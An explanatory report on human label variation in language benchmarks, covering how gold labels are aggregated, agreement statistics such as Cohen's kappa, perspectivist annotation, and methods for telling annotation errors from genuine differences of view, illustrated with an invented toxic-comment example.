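# Human label variation and the limits of single gold labels in language benchmarks

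## How a benchmark gets its labels

Human label variation occurs when people label the same item differently and each label is a defensible reading of the item and the task. For example, one careful reader may call an online comment toxic while another calls it merely sarcastic. This variation matters for language benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, sentences or comments that researchers use to score language models. Many benchmarks store a single answer as correct for each item even when the people who labeled it disagreed, and a model gets credit only for matching that answer.

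The people who assign the labels are called annotators. Some are experts, such as linguists or doctors, but many are crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks on platforms like Amazon Mechanical Turk. An item's gold label is the single answer that the benchmark treats as correct, and researchers often call the full set of gold labels the "ground truth".

### From a comment to a score

*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure in six steps. Developers choose the texts, define what they want to study, write a labelling scheme with guidelines, have several people label the texts, measure how much those people agree, and merge the labels, typically by majority vote.

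An invented example illustrates those steps. Someone comments on a news story about a local election, "Another genius who shouldn't be allowed near a ballot box." Developers building a toxicity benchmark collect this comment and thousands of others, to be labeled either toxic or not toxic. Their guidelines define a comment as toxic if it is rude enough that a reasonable person might leave the discussion. Threats and slurs count, harsh criticism of a policy does not, and there is no rule about sarcasm.

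Five annotators read a comment. Three see an insult aimed at another person and label it "toxic", while two see ordinary political sarcasm and label it "not toxic". The developers record the majority label, "toxic", as the gold label. A researcher later tests a model on the benchmark, and it labels the comment "not toxic". Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label, so this answer counts as an error. Missing a death threat that all five annotators had labeled "toxic" would lower the model's accuracy by the same amount.

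Aggregation turns several annotators' labels into one, and the choice of rule can determine whether an item stays in the benchmark. Some projects require near-unanimity and discard items that fall short; a threshold of four votes out of five would exclude the ballot-box comment. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of the papers where aggregation applied, 34% reported a majority vote, 14% had a skilled person settle each item, and 46% left the method unclear or unstated. The sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, and Klie and colleagues suspect that practice elsewhere is worse.

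More elaborate methods weight the votes. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that each item has a hidden true label and each annotator has a characteristic pattern of errors, and it estimates both together from the whole dataset. Suppose it estimates that the three "toxic" voters are right 60% of the time and the two "not toxic" voters 90% of the time, and that both labels are equally likely beforehand. The five votes then have probability 0.6³ × 0.1² = 0.0022 if the comment is truly toxic, and 0.4³ × 0.9² = 0.0518 if it is not. The method would therefore give "not toxic" a probability of 96%, despite the majority vote. This is an improvement if the three are careless, but if they are quicker to take offence, the method treats their different outlook as error. Klie and colleagues found only two papers that used the Dawid and Skene method.

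Benchmark users often treat a label as infallible. This report calls such a label an oracle label, whether it comes from one annotator, an expert, the text's author or a vote. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from LabelMe, a collection of photographs sorted by scene. One photograph has the gold label "street", but every crowd annotator who saw it chose "inside city", which is also a fair description. A model that also chose "inside city" would be marked wrong.

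The vote discards an estimate of the label distribution, which is the share of a stated population that would give each label to the item. This annotator population is the group whose judgments the benchmark is meant to represent. For the ballot-box comment, it might be the newspaper's adult readers. Five annotators are a small sample, so three votes out of five is a rough estimate. If only 40% of the readers would call the comment toxic, a random panel of five would still return a "toxic" majority about 32% of the time. The gold label can therefore go against the majority of the people it is supposed to represent, even when nobody has made a mistake. Developers seldom give enough information to check this. Of the datasets with separate annotator labels that Frenda and colleagues reviewed, only a few came with any description of the annotators.

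### Percentage agreement and kappa

Developers normally look for problems at the fifth step, measuring agreement. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends it only as a baseline, because two people will agree on some items by chance. Here are invented counts for two annotators who each labelled the same 100 comments.

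| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: toxic** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A: not toxic** | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 75 = 85 comments, so percentage agreement is 85%. But both of them call most comments "not toxic", and that alone produces a lot of matches. Imagine that each kept the same overall rates and handed out the labels at random. Both would say "toxic" on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of comments and "not toxic" on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, which makes 71% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes that part:

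κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. These two annotators' agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect. If each of them had called exactly half the comments toxic, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

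Kappa is one of several agreement coefficients. Others, such as Krippendorff's alpha, can handle more than two annotators and missing labels. These coefficients can also mislead, especially when one label is rare. Even a reliable coefficient measures only how much annotators disagree, not why they disagree. A kappa of 0.48 could result from careless annotators, vague guidelines or comments that can be read two ways.

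### How disagreement became a defect

Computational linguists adopted kappa to measure agreement between coders while correcting for chance. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, Carletta (1996) recalls that researchers on discourse and dialogue used to print examples and let readers decide whether the analysis was plausible. By the 1990s, their colleagues wanted evidence that other people could make the same judgments. Carletta examined four arguments for reliability from recent studies and found that each used a different measure and none allowed for chance. She showed that this could be misleading, since two coders who each put 95% of items in the first of two categories would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. She proposed kappa, which was already established in content analysis, the social-science practice of sorting texts into categories. She argued that research cannot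 be replicated if a second group of people cannot reproduce its labels.

The statistic came with a rule of thumb from the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff that values above 0.8 count as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support tentative conclusions. Carletta passed on his caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on the intended use of the labels, but the thresholds spread more widely than the caveat. Klie and colleagues point out that such cut-offs have no theoretical foundation, and that about half of the papers reporting an agreement value did not interpret it.

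When agreement is used to measure quality, raising agreement looks like raising quality. Hovy and colleagues (2006) described OntoNotes, a large corpus of news text annotated for meaning, as "constructed at 90% interannotator agreement". To reach such a figure, project managers commonly retrain annotators, tighten the guidelines, merge labels that people confuse, dismiss annotators who keep departing from the majority, and delete the items on which people split. Klie and colleagues list these methods among accepted good practice, some with warnings. The methods can remove genuine mistakes, but they can also remove the ballot-box comment or impose a label on it. If the developers added a rule that sarcasm about voters is toxic, their five annotators would agree and the kappa would rise, even though nobody's reading of the comment had changed.

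### The attack on one truth

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made that objection central to a broader critique. Annotators read sentences from medical text, each with two highlighted terms, and chose the relation that the sentence expressed between them. One sentence reports that gadolinium agents used in patients with severe kidney failure show signs of a particular disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". The scheme defines the two relations differently, yet neither experts nor laypeople could tell which one the sentence expressed. Another sentence states that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Annotators split on this sentence because it implies that antibiotics treat typhus but does not say so. They all agreed on a sentence that plainly calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Since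 annotators disagreed more when sentences were less clear, Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement was a signal worth keeping.

"Truth Is a Lie: Crowd Truth and the Seven Myths of Human Annotation" reports that more detailed guidelines reduced disagreement without improving the labels. Its best example is a rule from a 2002 information-extraction programme that required annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. Annotators therefore had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital, even though the sentence said she had come somewhere else to get away from it.

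"Truth Is a Lie: Crowd Truth and the Seven Myths of Human Annotation" (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) lists the belief in one correct interpretation as its first myth. Two others are that experts always annotate better and that one annotator per item is enough. The paper reports that standard practice often left more than 90% of a dataset to a single annotator. In Aroyo and Welty's own trial with 30 sentences, the spread of labels changed when they went from 10 workers to 20, but changed little from 20 to 30.

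Their alternative, crowd truth, keeps the vote counts. It treats an item's votes as a vector and scores each label by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the label's axis. The ballot-box comment has the vector (3, 2), whose length is √13, so "toxic" scores 3/√13 = 0.83 and "not toxic" scores 2/√13 = 0.55. On a unanimous item, the chosen label scores 1 and the other scores 0. An evaluation can then give less weight to items that people found hard to settle, so that a model is penalized less for getting them wrong.

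Aroyo and Welty's examples are persuasive, but their thesis that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative goes well beyond them. Some sentences support two readings, but that doesn't mean all do. Their own method also marks workers as low quality if they persistently disagree with the crowd and agree with hardly anyone else, which makes sense only if some labels are simply bad. Later figures also suggest that the thesis is too broad. Uma and colleagues report that in Phrase Detectives, a corpus in which people decide what pronouns and other phrases refer to, 64.3% of items drew some disagreement but only about 9% were ambiguous, so most of the disagreement there had another source.

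### From "disagreement" to "variation"

It was becoming awkward to use one word for both mistakes and defensible second readings. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed "human label variation" for plausible differences in annotation and kept "error" for things like lapses of attention. She objected to "disagreement" because it implies that the competing views cannot all hold. They arguably can for the ballot-box comment, which is both an insult and ordinary political sarcasm. Plank intended the new term to connect separate lines of research that used names such as "hard cases", "human uncertainty" and "contested labels".

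Plank thought gold labels were sensible where people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but often senseless for a question like "Is this comment toxic?" Her definition requires somebody to judge which differences are plausible, and she called separating errors from signal an unsolved challenge. Her most practical request was that developers publish every annotator's label, even if only for a small part of a dataset.

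Others call the same idea perspectivism, the view that datasets should keep the separate judgments of different annotators and that models should be judged against them. Frenda and colleagues distinguish a weak form, which stops at collecting and analysing the separate labels, from a strong form, which also uses them to train or test models. When Uma and colleagues trained models with many methods on datasets with several labels per item, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on whether they scored the models against single labels or against the spread of human labels.

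Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, reviewed more than 120 works and sorted the causes of disagreement into the data (an ambiguous text), the task (unclear instructions, a fine-grained scale) and the annotator. The effects of the task itself remain little studied. They describe how researchers moved from predicting a consensus label to predicting each annotator's label, then the labels of groups, and lately the whole distribution of labels, though few systems attempt the last. They also warn that researchers tend to take the disagreement in a dataset as given, even though it depends partly on how the developers ran the annotation, which makes levels of disagreement hard to compare across papers.

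That survey covers people who already model disagreement, but ordinary practice seems to have changed less. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the dominant approach still treats disagreement as noise. The review is qualitative and openly critical, so it gives no rate to compare with the counts by Klie and colleagues. It also identifies a newer practice in which a model proposes the label and a person only checks it. People tend to favour a suggested answer they see first, so annotators can agree because they all started from the same suggestion.

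The benchmark labels the ballot-box comment "toxic", although two of the five people who read it disagreed. The label leaves out their votes and their reasons. It also depends on who was on the panel, and five people from another community or country might have voted the other way. If readers are divided over many such comments, no model's labels can match every reader's judgments, so it is unclear how high a score on this benchmark could go.

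## What could make a label the right one

Storing "toxic" as the only correct answer for the ballot-box comment makes sense if a particular argument holds. Developers rarely write it out, though *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes its first assumption, that every item has a single correct label, as the traditional one in evaluating language systems. The whole argument goes:

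1. Each item has one correct label.
2. Each annotator's label is a noisy reading of the correct one, much as a cheap thermometer gives a noisy reading of the temperature.
3. Combining several annotators' labels removes the noise.
4. So the combined label is the standard for scoring a model.

Combining labels can remove noise. Suppose that a correct label exists and that each annotator has a 70% chance of giving it, independently of the others. A majority of five is then right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. But if each annotator has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the comment depends on slang that most of them don't know, adding annotators makes the result worse. A majority of five is then right about 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 15%.

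A vote also fails to remove mistakes that annotators share. Aroyo and Welty showed medical experts a sentence about the first physician to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked the sentence as expressing "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, although the sentence mentions only a relationship. Crowdworkers read it more literally and marked no relation. More experts would probably have made the same mistake.

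This arithmetic doesn't show that a correct label exists. If none does, a larger panel only estimates the most common opinion more precisely. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label, which assumes that the item has one. Munir and colleagues call treating annotators as thermometers the "noisy sensor" fallacy, because a statistical model built on that assumption can only treat a second legitimate view as error.

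Whether a correct label exists depends on which question the annotators are answering. The table lists five kinds of question and the person, if any, who could serve as an oracle (a source of infallible labels) for each.

| Question | What makes a label right | Possible oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Which sense of "java" does this sentence use? | The words, their context and ordinary usage | Any competent reader with enough context |
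| Did the author mean this as sarcasm? | The author's intention at the time | The author, if honest and able to remember |
| Do readers find this offensive? | The reactions of a stated population | Nobody; a survey can estimate the answer |
| Does Maria find this funny? | Maria's own reaction | Maria |
| Does this post break the policy? | The policy, applied to the post | Whoever has authority to interpret the policy |

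### A fact about a word

The argument for a single gold label works well for a sentence like "He spilled java all over the keyboard", where "java" means coffee. Someone who chooses the programming language has made a mistake, and a vote among a few attentive readers will almost certainly correct it.

The chat message "my brother gave up java last year" could mean that he stopped drinking coffee or that he stopped writing software, and even a hundred readers with only this message could not tell which. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, call such an input ambiguous, because the information needed to judge it is incomplete. They contrast it with "polyphonic" input, whose meaning is clear but on which people hold different valid views. Their example is "I hate boomers", which everybody understands, though people differ over whether boomers can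 be the target of hate speech.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. One more line of the chat would show what "java" meant, but no amount of context would resolve the dispute about boomers. Until the developers supply that line, annotators can honestly label the message only as "can't tell", an option many labelling schemes don't offer.

### What the author meant, and what readers heard

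Whether a tweet is sarcastic looks like a question with an ideal oracle, since the writer knows what they meant. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it in plain terms. One had tweeted that staring into the fridge without choosing anything was a cool way to diet, and explained that the tweet made fun of indecision and wasn't about a real diet. Three readers then labelled part of the collection, and Oprea and Magdy compared the readers' majority label with the writer's own.

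| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| **Author: sarcastic** | 61 | 26 |
| **Author: not sarcastic** | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed the sarcasm in 26 (30%) of the 87 tweets that their authors meant sarcastically. Of the 111 tweets that readers called sarcastic, 50 (45%) were sincere. If a benchmark used the readers' majority label as its gold label, a model that identified every author's intention correctly would score 83% (383 of these 459 tweets).

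The majority vote did help, though. Pairs of readers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.36 to 0.39, while the counts above give a kappa of about 0.51 between the readers' majority and the author. This fits the thermometer picture fairly well, since one reader is a poor guide to what a stranger meant and three are somewhat better. Thirty readers would probably not close the gap, because they would all lack the same background about the author.

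Authors are not fully reliable judges of their own tweets either. They submitted 1,236 tweets as sarcastic, some of them years old, but only 777 remained after quality checks and a review by a linguist, who removed tweets whose explanations were unclear or unjustified. All but one of the 3,708 non-sarcastic tweets remained, so the linguist's review probably accounts for most of the loss. The final labels therefore depend on the linguist's judgment as well as the author's.

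An easier way to get authors' labels is to use the tags that some people add to their own posts, such as "/s" for sarcasm on Reddit. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (2017) gathered more than a million sarcastic statements this way, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a benchmark for language models, draws its sarcasm questions from that corpus. Although a tag is decent evidence that the author was being sarcastic, a missing tag is weak evidence of sincerity. None of the tweets in iSarcasm carried the usual hashtags, so a tag-based method would have labelled all 777 sarcastic ones "not sarcastic". Authors may also add a tag precisely when they expect people to misread them. In an older Twitter dataset that Oprea and Magdy checked, annotators who saw the tweets with the tags removed had labelled 58% of the tagged tweets "not sarcastic".

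Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, collected sarcasm labels from both writers and readers for 7,040 replies, which they call the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus. Participants imagined situations, such as a friend giving them a watering can for their birthday although they own no plants, and typed what they would say. They rated their own replies for sarcasm only after answering every situation, so the rating task could not prompt them to be sarcastic. Six other people then rated each participant's replies in the first round of the study, and four did so in the second. Participants counted 31% of the replies as sarcastic and the readers 34%. These similar totals don't show that the two groups agreed on which replies were sarcastic. In iSarcasm, the totals were 19% and 24%, and the two labels still differed on 17% of the tweets.

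Jang and Frassinelli also trained three small language models on each set of labels and tested them on new replies with the same kind of label. They measured performance by F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. When the models saw the situation along with the reply, they scored 0.72 to 0.73 on readers' labels and 0.67 to 0.68 on authors' labels. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that a model, like an observer, has to infer intention from outward signs. If so, readers' labels are easier to predict because readers relied on the same signs, but being easier to predict doesn't make them better evidence of what the author meant.

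Which label to use depends on the purpose. Oprea and Magdy point out that someone mining tweets for opinions needs the author's intention, while someone detecting hate speech also has to consider how different audiences might take a post. A "sarcasm detection" benchmark could test either ability, so its developers should state which one.

### Offence and taste

The correct answer to whether the newspaper's readers find the ballot-box comment offensive is the share of them who do. Suppose it is 40%. An annotator who takes no offence belongs to the other 60%, and her label is one draw from the population, not an error. Adding annotators makes the estimate of the share more precise. Its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), falls from about 22 percentage points with five annotators to about 5 with a hundred. However many people respond, the 40–60 split remains, because it reflects a real difference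 among readers rather than noise.

A developer can still ask which reaction is more common, in which case "not offensive" is the correct label. A model that answers "offensive" has misjudged the majority's reaction, which is a less serious error than misunderstanding the comment. The correct label depends on whom the survey covers and how it weights groups.

The question "Is this funny?" has no answer until somebody specifies to whom. If the question is about Maria, her reaction determines the answer. Some noise remains, since she may laugh at a joke on Monday but not on Friday, when she is tired. Asking her several times and taking her most frequent answer, her primary label, would reduce that noise. Her neighbours' answers could only help us guess hers. A humour benchmark with one gold label per joke measures something like each joke's popularity with the annotators.

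Kraus and Kroll sort these cases differently, using a scale from content analysis. At one end is "manifest" content, such as how often the name Susan occurs in a document, where a deviating label is wrong. Further along are tasks like saying what an image shows, for which developers can write good definitions but should still expect some reasonable disagreement. At the far end are tasks that people can complete only by drawing on their own experiences and beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. They hold that the single true label disappears as one moves along the scale. That seems right for humour but less so for sarcasm, because readers draw heavily on their own background to detect sarcasm, yet the author's intention still makes one answer correct.

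### Creating a right answer by writing a rule

Developers can also make one label correct by setting a rule. In an example from Khurana and colleagues, an annotator could mark "Berlin" as a place or as an organization in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". Neither choice is a mistake until a guideline specifies which label to use for city names that stand for governments.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) built a general framework on this choice in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Under the prescriptive paradigm, developers write one view into the guidelines and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. Under the descriptive paradigm, developers invite annotators to give their own views, and the dataset works like a very detailed opinion survey. Röttger and colleagues don't rank either paradigm above the other. They criticize the common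 practice of choosing neither, which yields labels that don't record an interpretable range of beliefs or apply a single belief consistently.

To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
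| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group is the most informative of the three. Its members were given an official-sounding question and a definition, yet they agreed with each other no more than people who were giving personal opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Annotators agreed more only when they had the detailed guidelines. The experiment tested only one set of guidelines on 200 posts, so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks.

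The prescriptive choice is easiest to defend when somebody has to enforce a policy. A social media company must decide whether a post stays up, and two users who post the same thing should get the same decision no matter which moderator reviews it. A model that helps with this work should apply the company's policy, so a benchmark should score it against that policy rather than public opinion. Written rules also let people see and challenge the chosen view. A user who thinks that political sarcasm should never count as toxic can object to a written rule far more easily than to the unstated outlook of five crowdworkers. Under such rules, disagreement also becomes useful for quality control, since it means either that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work.

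*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, calls a gold label appropriate under prescriptive guidelines and counterproductive under descriptive ones. Descriptive guidelines, however, can require many annotators. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds per item, and they mention one study that recruited 641 people for only 15 texts.

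Developers who choose the prescriptive route have to show annotators the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, including a school meal policy and a set of rules for an online forum, each of which prohibited three features. Some participants saw the code and judged whether an item broke it. Others never saw the code and only reported which features were present, and the researchers inferred violations from their answers. Although the two methods are logically equivalent, participants found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, across 2,000 items per code with 20 people judging each item in each condition. The results differed significantly for 3.5% of the forum comments and 37.8% of the meals. Telling the people who reported features what the judgment was for did not remove the gap. People seem to apply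 a stricter standard when their answer amounts to an accusation, so a benchmark for policy enforcement cannot safely use labels from people who were only describing what they saw.

### Where the rules run out

Detailed rules reduce disagreement but do not end it. Three researchers who relabelled hate speech data for *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) used the United Nations definition and developed their own standards for applying it. They reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.52, compared with 0.68 for an author's stance and 0.71 for sentiment towards a topic. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), experts read Greek, Italian and British law and judged whether tweets were prosecutable. They also disagreed, mostly over whether a tweet incited violence.

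*HateDay* (2024) is at most weak evidence to the contrary. Its annotators followed extensive prescriptive guidelines, and all three who labelled a tweet agreed 93.4% of the time. But the tweets were a representative sample of one day on Twitter, where most posts are plainly not hateful, and agreement on those posts reveals little about the hard ones.

Röttger and colleagues accept that some subjectivity will persist, because no guideline covers every case and annotators fill the gaps with personal judgment. The test in the ballot-box guidelines, for example, is whether a reasonable person might leave the discussion, and each annotator has to imagine that person. The developers have in effect asked about readers' reactions, but they will score the answers as if they had asked about a policy. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for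 each label. Developers could then see whether two people applied different rules or read the same rule differently.

Stricter rules can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting its coders to agree. They did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. That label may well have been correct by the project's own definitions, but few viewers would recognize it as a description of violence.

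When a rule doesn't settle a case, someone with authority still can. When judges on a divided court vote, the law makes the majority's ruling binding, so their vote creates the answer. A vote among crowdworkers lacks that authority unless the developers openly adopt it as their policy. Otherwise, the vote is only evidence about which label is right, and something else has to make that label right.

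### Variation as an end in itself

In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) argue that human label variation deserves preserving for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). They describe researchers as first discarding variation as noise and later using it as a signal to improve models, and they want preserving it to become a design principle. When an AI system must reach a single decision, they propose that it also keep a record of the opposing views, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions.

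Whether label variation is a signal or an end in itself matters when keeping it doesn't help a model. If developers store separate labels only to improve accuracy, they may drop them once accuracy stops improving. Xu and colleagues think the developers would still lose something, because the labels reflect the plurality of human values. Their main concern is preference data, in which people compare a model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. One annotator prefers an answer that gives five blue cocktail recipes straight away, while another prefers one that starts with a friendly introduction. The paper cites research on two such datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. It recommends recruiting annotators the way surveys recruit respondents, publishing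 each person's choices, and collecting ratings as well as comparisons. The paper presents no new experiments and acknowledges that these changes would cost more.

The position is harder to accept for racism and sexism than for the cocktail example. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) treats every hate speech annotation as a valid expression of the annotator's perspective. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) had already objected to that approach in *Subjective Isms?* because it gives all positions on sexism or racism equal validity. They separate offence, which is a personal experience, from hate, which depends on whether a statement carries a stereotype that a culture recognizes. A reader who agrees that "women need to be protected" may take no offence and not want to call the sentence sexist, but it still expresses a stereotype about women. They also cite research in which white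 annotators were far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. On this account, many dissenting labels come from people who cannot recognize the racism or sexism in a statement. An item then has a right label, relative to a time and a culture, and a majority vote can miss it if most of the annotators lack the relevant experience.

This is a serious objection to the idea that every label is valid. It is less serious for Xu and colleagues, who want to preserve only legitimate disagreement, and keeping a label doesn't commit anyone to scoring it as correct. But their position then depends mostly on what counts as "legitimate", and their paper gives no test for that. Taken literally, the *Selbstzweck* claim also oddly implies that something valuable would be lost if annotators came to agree after learning what a slur meant. Presumably what matters is hearing people's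 considered views, and variation is valuable when it reflects them.

Cercas Curry and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They grant that cultural norms have unclear boundaries, that a complete set of rules may be impossible to write, and that developers may not know which annotators have the experience to recognize a given case. *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations* takes the more moderate view that some items have only one acceptable answer, others have several, and the crowd is not always right about either. That view seems the most defensible, but developers still have to work out which items are which. Xu and colleagues concede in an appendix that separating genuine variation from error remains difficult, even when annotators explain their labels.

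## Telling annotation error from genuine variation

Two of the five annotators labelled the ballot-box comment "not toxic". The developers can't tell why from the votes alone, but their response should depend on the reason.

| Cause | What might have happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator meant "toxic" and clicked the wrong button | Correcting the label |
| Unclear instructions | The guidelines don't mention sarcasm, so annotators made up their own rules | Writing a rule |
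| Ambiguous text | The "genius" could be a politician in the story or another reader | Showing the conversation |
| Difference of view | An annotator saw the insult and thought it acceptable in politics | Keeping both labels |

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of labeling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility (nobody could label the item correctly), subjectivity and the annotator's identity. They separate these because problems that look alike in the finished labels often require changes to different parts of the annotation process. Xu and Jurgens point out that people from different groups may resolve an ambiguous text in systematically different ways, so ambiguity and identity can both contribute to a single disagreement.

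More votes would not reveal the cause. Suppose 100 people label the comment and 20 choose "not toxic". A fifth of readers may firmly hold that view. Or everyone may consider the comment toxic but have a 20% chance of choosing the wrong label by mistake. Or everyone may be undecided, and each person answers "not toxic" one time in five. All three would produce about 20 dissenting votes from 100 people and about 200 from 1,000.

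Developers may then fall back on what they already believe about the task. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, describe how this becomes circular: people take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use its supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Avoiding this circularity requires evidence other than the annotators' votes.

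### Asking the same person again

If 20 of 100 annotators disagree with the majority, having everyone label the item again would help explain why. If everyone holds a firm view, all 100 will repeat their first answers. If everyone is slipping or undecided, with an 80% chance of choosing the majority label each time, only about 68% will (0.8² + 0.2²). Gruber and colleagues similarly distinguish subjective questions, on which each person can have a fixed answer, from ambiguity, which also makes one person's answers vary. Researchers can use a formula to estimate noise from how often people contradict themselves, but not to separate slips from genuine indecision.

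Annotators often change their label when they see the same item again. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), 16 crowdworkers labeled 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four tasks: offensive language, sentiment, textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and anaphora (whether a phrase refers to something). On average, annotators repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, only a little more often than two different annotators agreed (66.7%). Both rates are probably higher across whole datasets, because the researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

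Abercrombie and colleagues proposed reading the two rates together. If annotators disagree with one another but each is consistent, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators are careless. To test this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, settling their differences by discussion. Their categories had no significant relationship with the agreement rates. But the researchers' own agreement before discussion was limited, with kappas from 0.02 for anaphora to 0.47 for entailment, so their categories were a poor standard for testing the proposal, which remains plausible but unconfirmed.

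Few projects have annotators label the same items twice, which can help tell error from genuine variation. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a library of more than 80,000 language-processing papers and found only 56 that reported how consistently annotators repeated their own labels. Of the papers that stated or implied how long annotators waited before relabelling, most had them do it in the same session, when they might have remembered their answers.

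A changed label is also not always a mistake. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the causal function of each, then repeated the task months later. The segment boundaries were much the same, but the labels differed. The changes followed a pattern, since both versions went through much the same sequence of functions but started it one step apart. That looks more like a reinterpretation of the story than a series of slips. The study covers only one reader and three texts, but that is enough to show that self-disagreement can have causes other than carelessness.

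### Asking for reasons

Annotators' reasons for their labels can show whether a surprising label comes from a slip or from a different reading. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected such reasons for 500 natural language inference items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In this task, annotators read a premise and decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

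Four annotators first gave each item one or more labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw every pair, including their own, without names attached, and made 7,732 judgments. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still thought their own explanation made sense.

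In one item, the premise says that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the premise gives no maximum price. Another chose "contradiction" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, and the fourth chose "entailment". In the second round, the annotators who had chosen "contradiction" and "entailment" both rejected their own explanations, which left "neutral" as the only remaining label.

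| | Label–explanation pairs | Different labels, summed over items | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Upheld by the annotator who wrote it | 1,712 | 749 | 0.50 |
| Upheld by at least two of the other three | 1,601 | 642 | 0.69 |

By the study's definition, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. The remaining 749 still averaged 1.5 labels per item, so removing errors left plenty of variation. The 15% applies to items that were already contentious, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate in inference datasets generally.

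The study also shows that vote counts identify errors poorly. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels from least to most popular among the four annotators, and 42 of the first 100 were errors. That is much better than the 15 or so expected from random selection, but at least one annotator still endorsed each of the other 58. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowdworkers did worse, with 35 errors in the first 100. Ranking by the other three annotators' judgments of each explanation placed 47 errors in the first 100, and using GPT-4, a 2023 language model that also read the explanations, placed 46 there.

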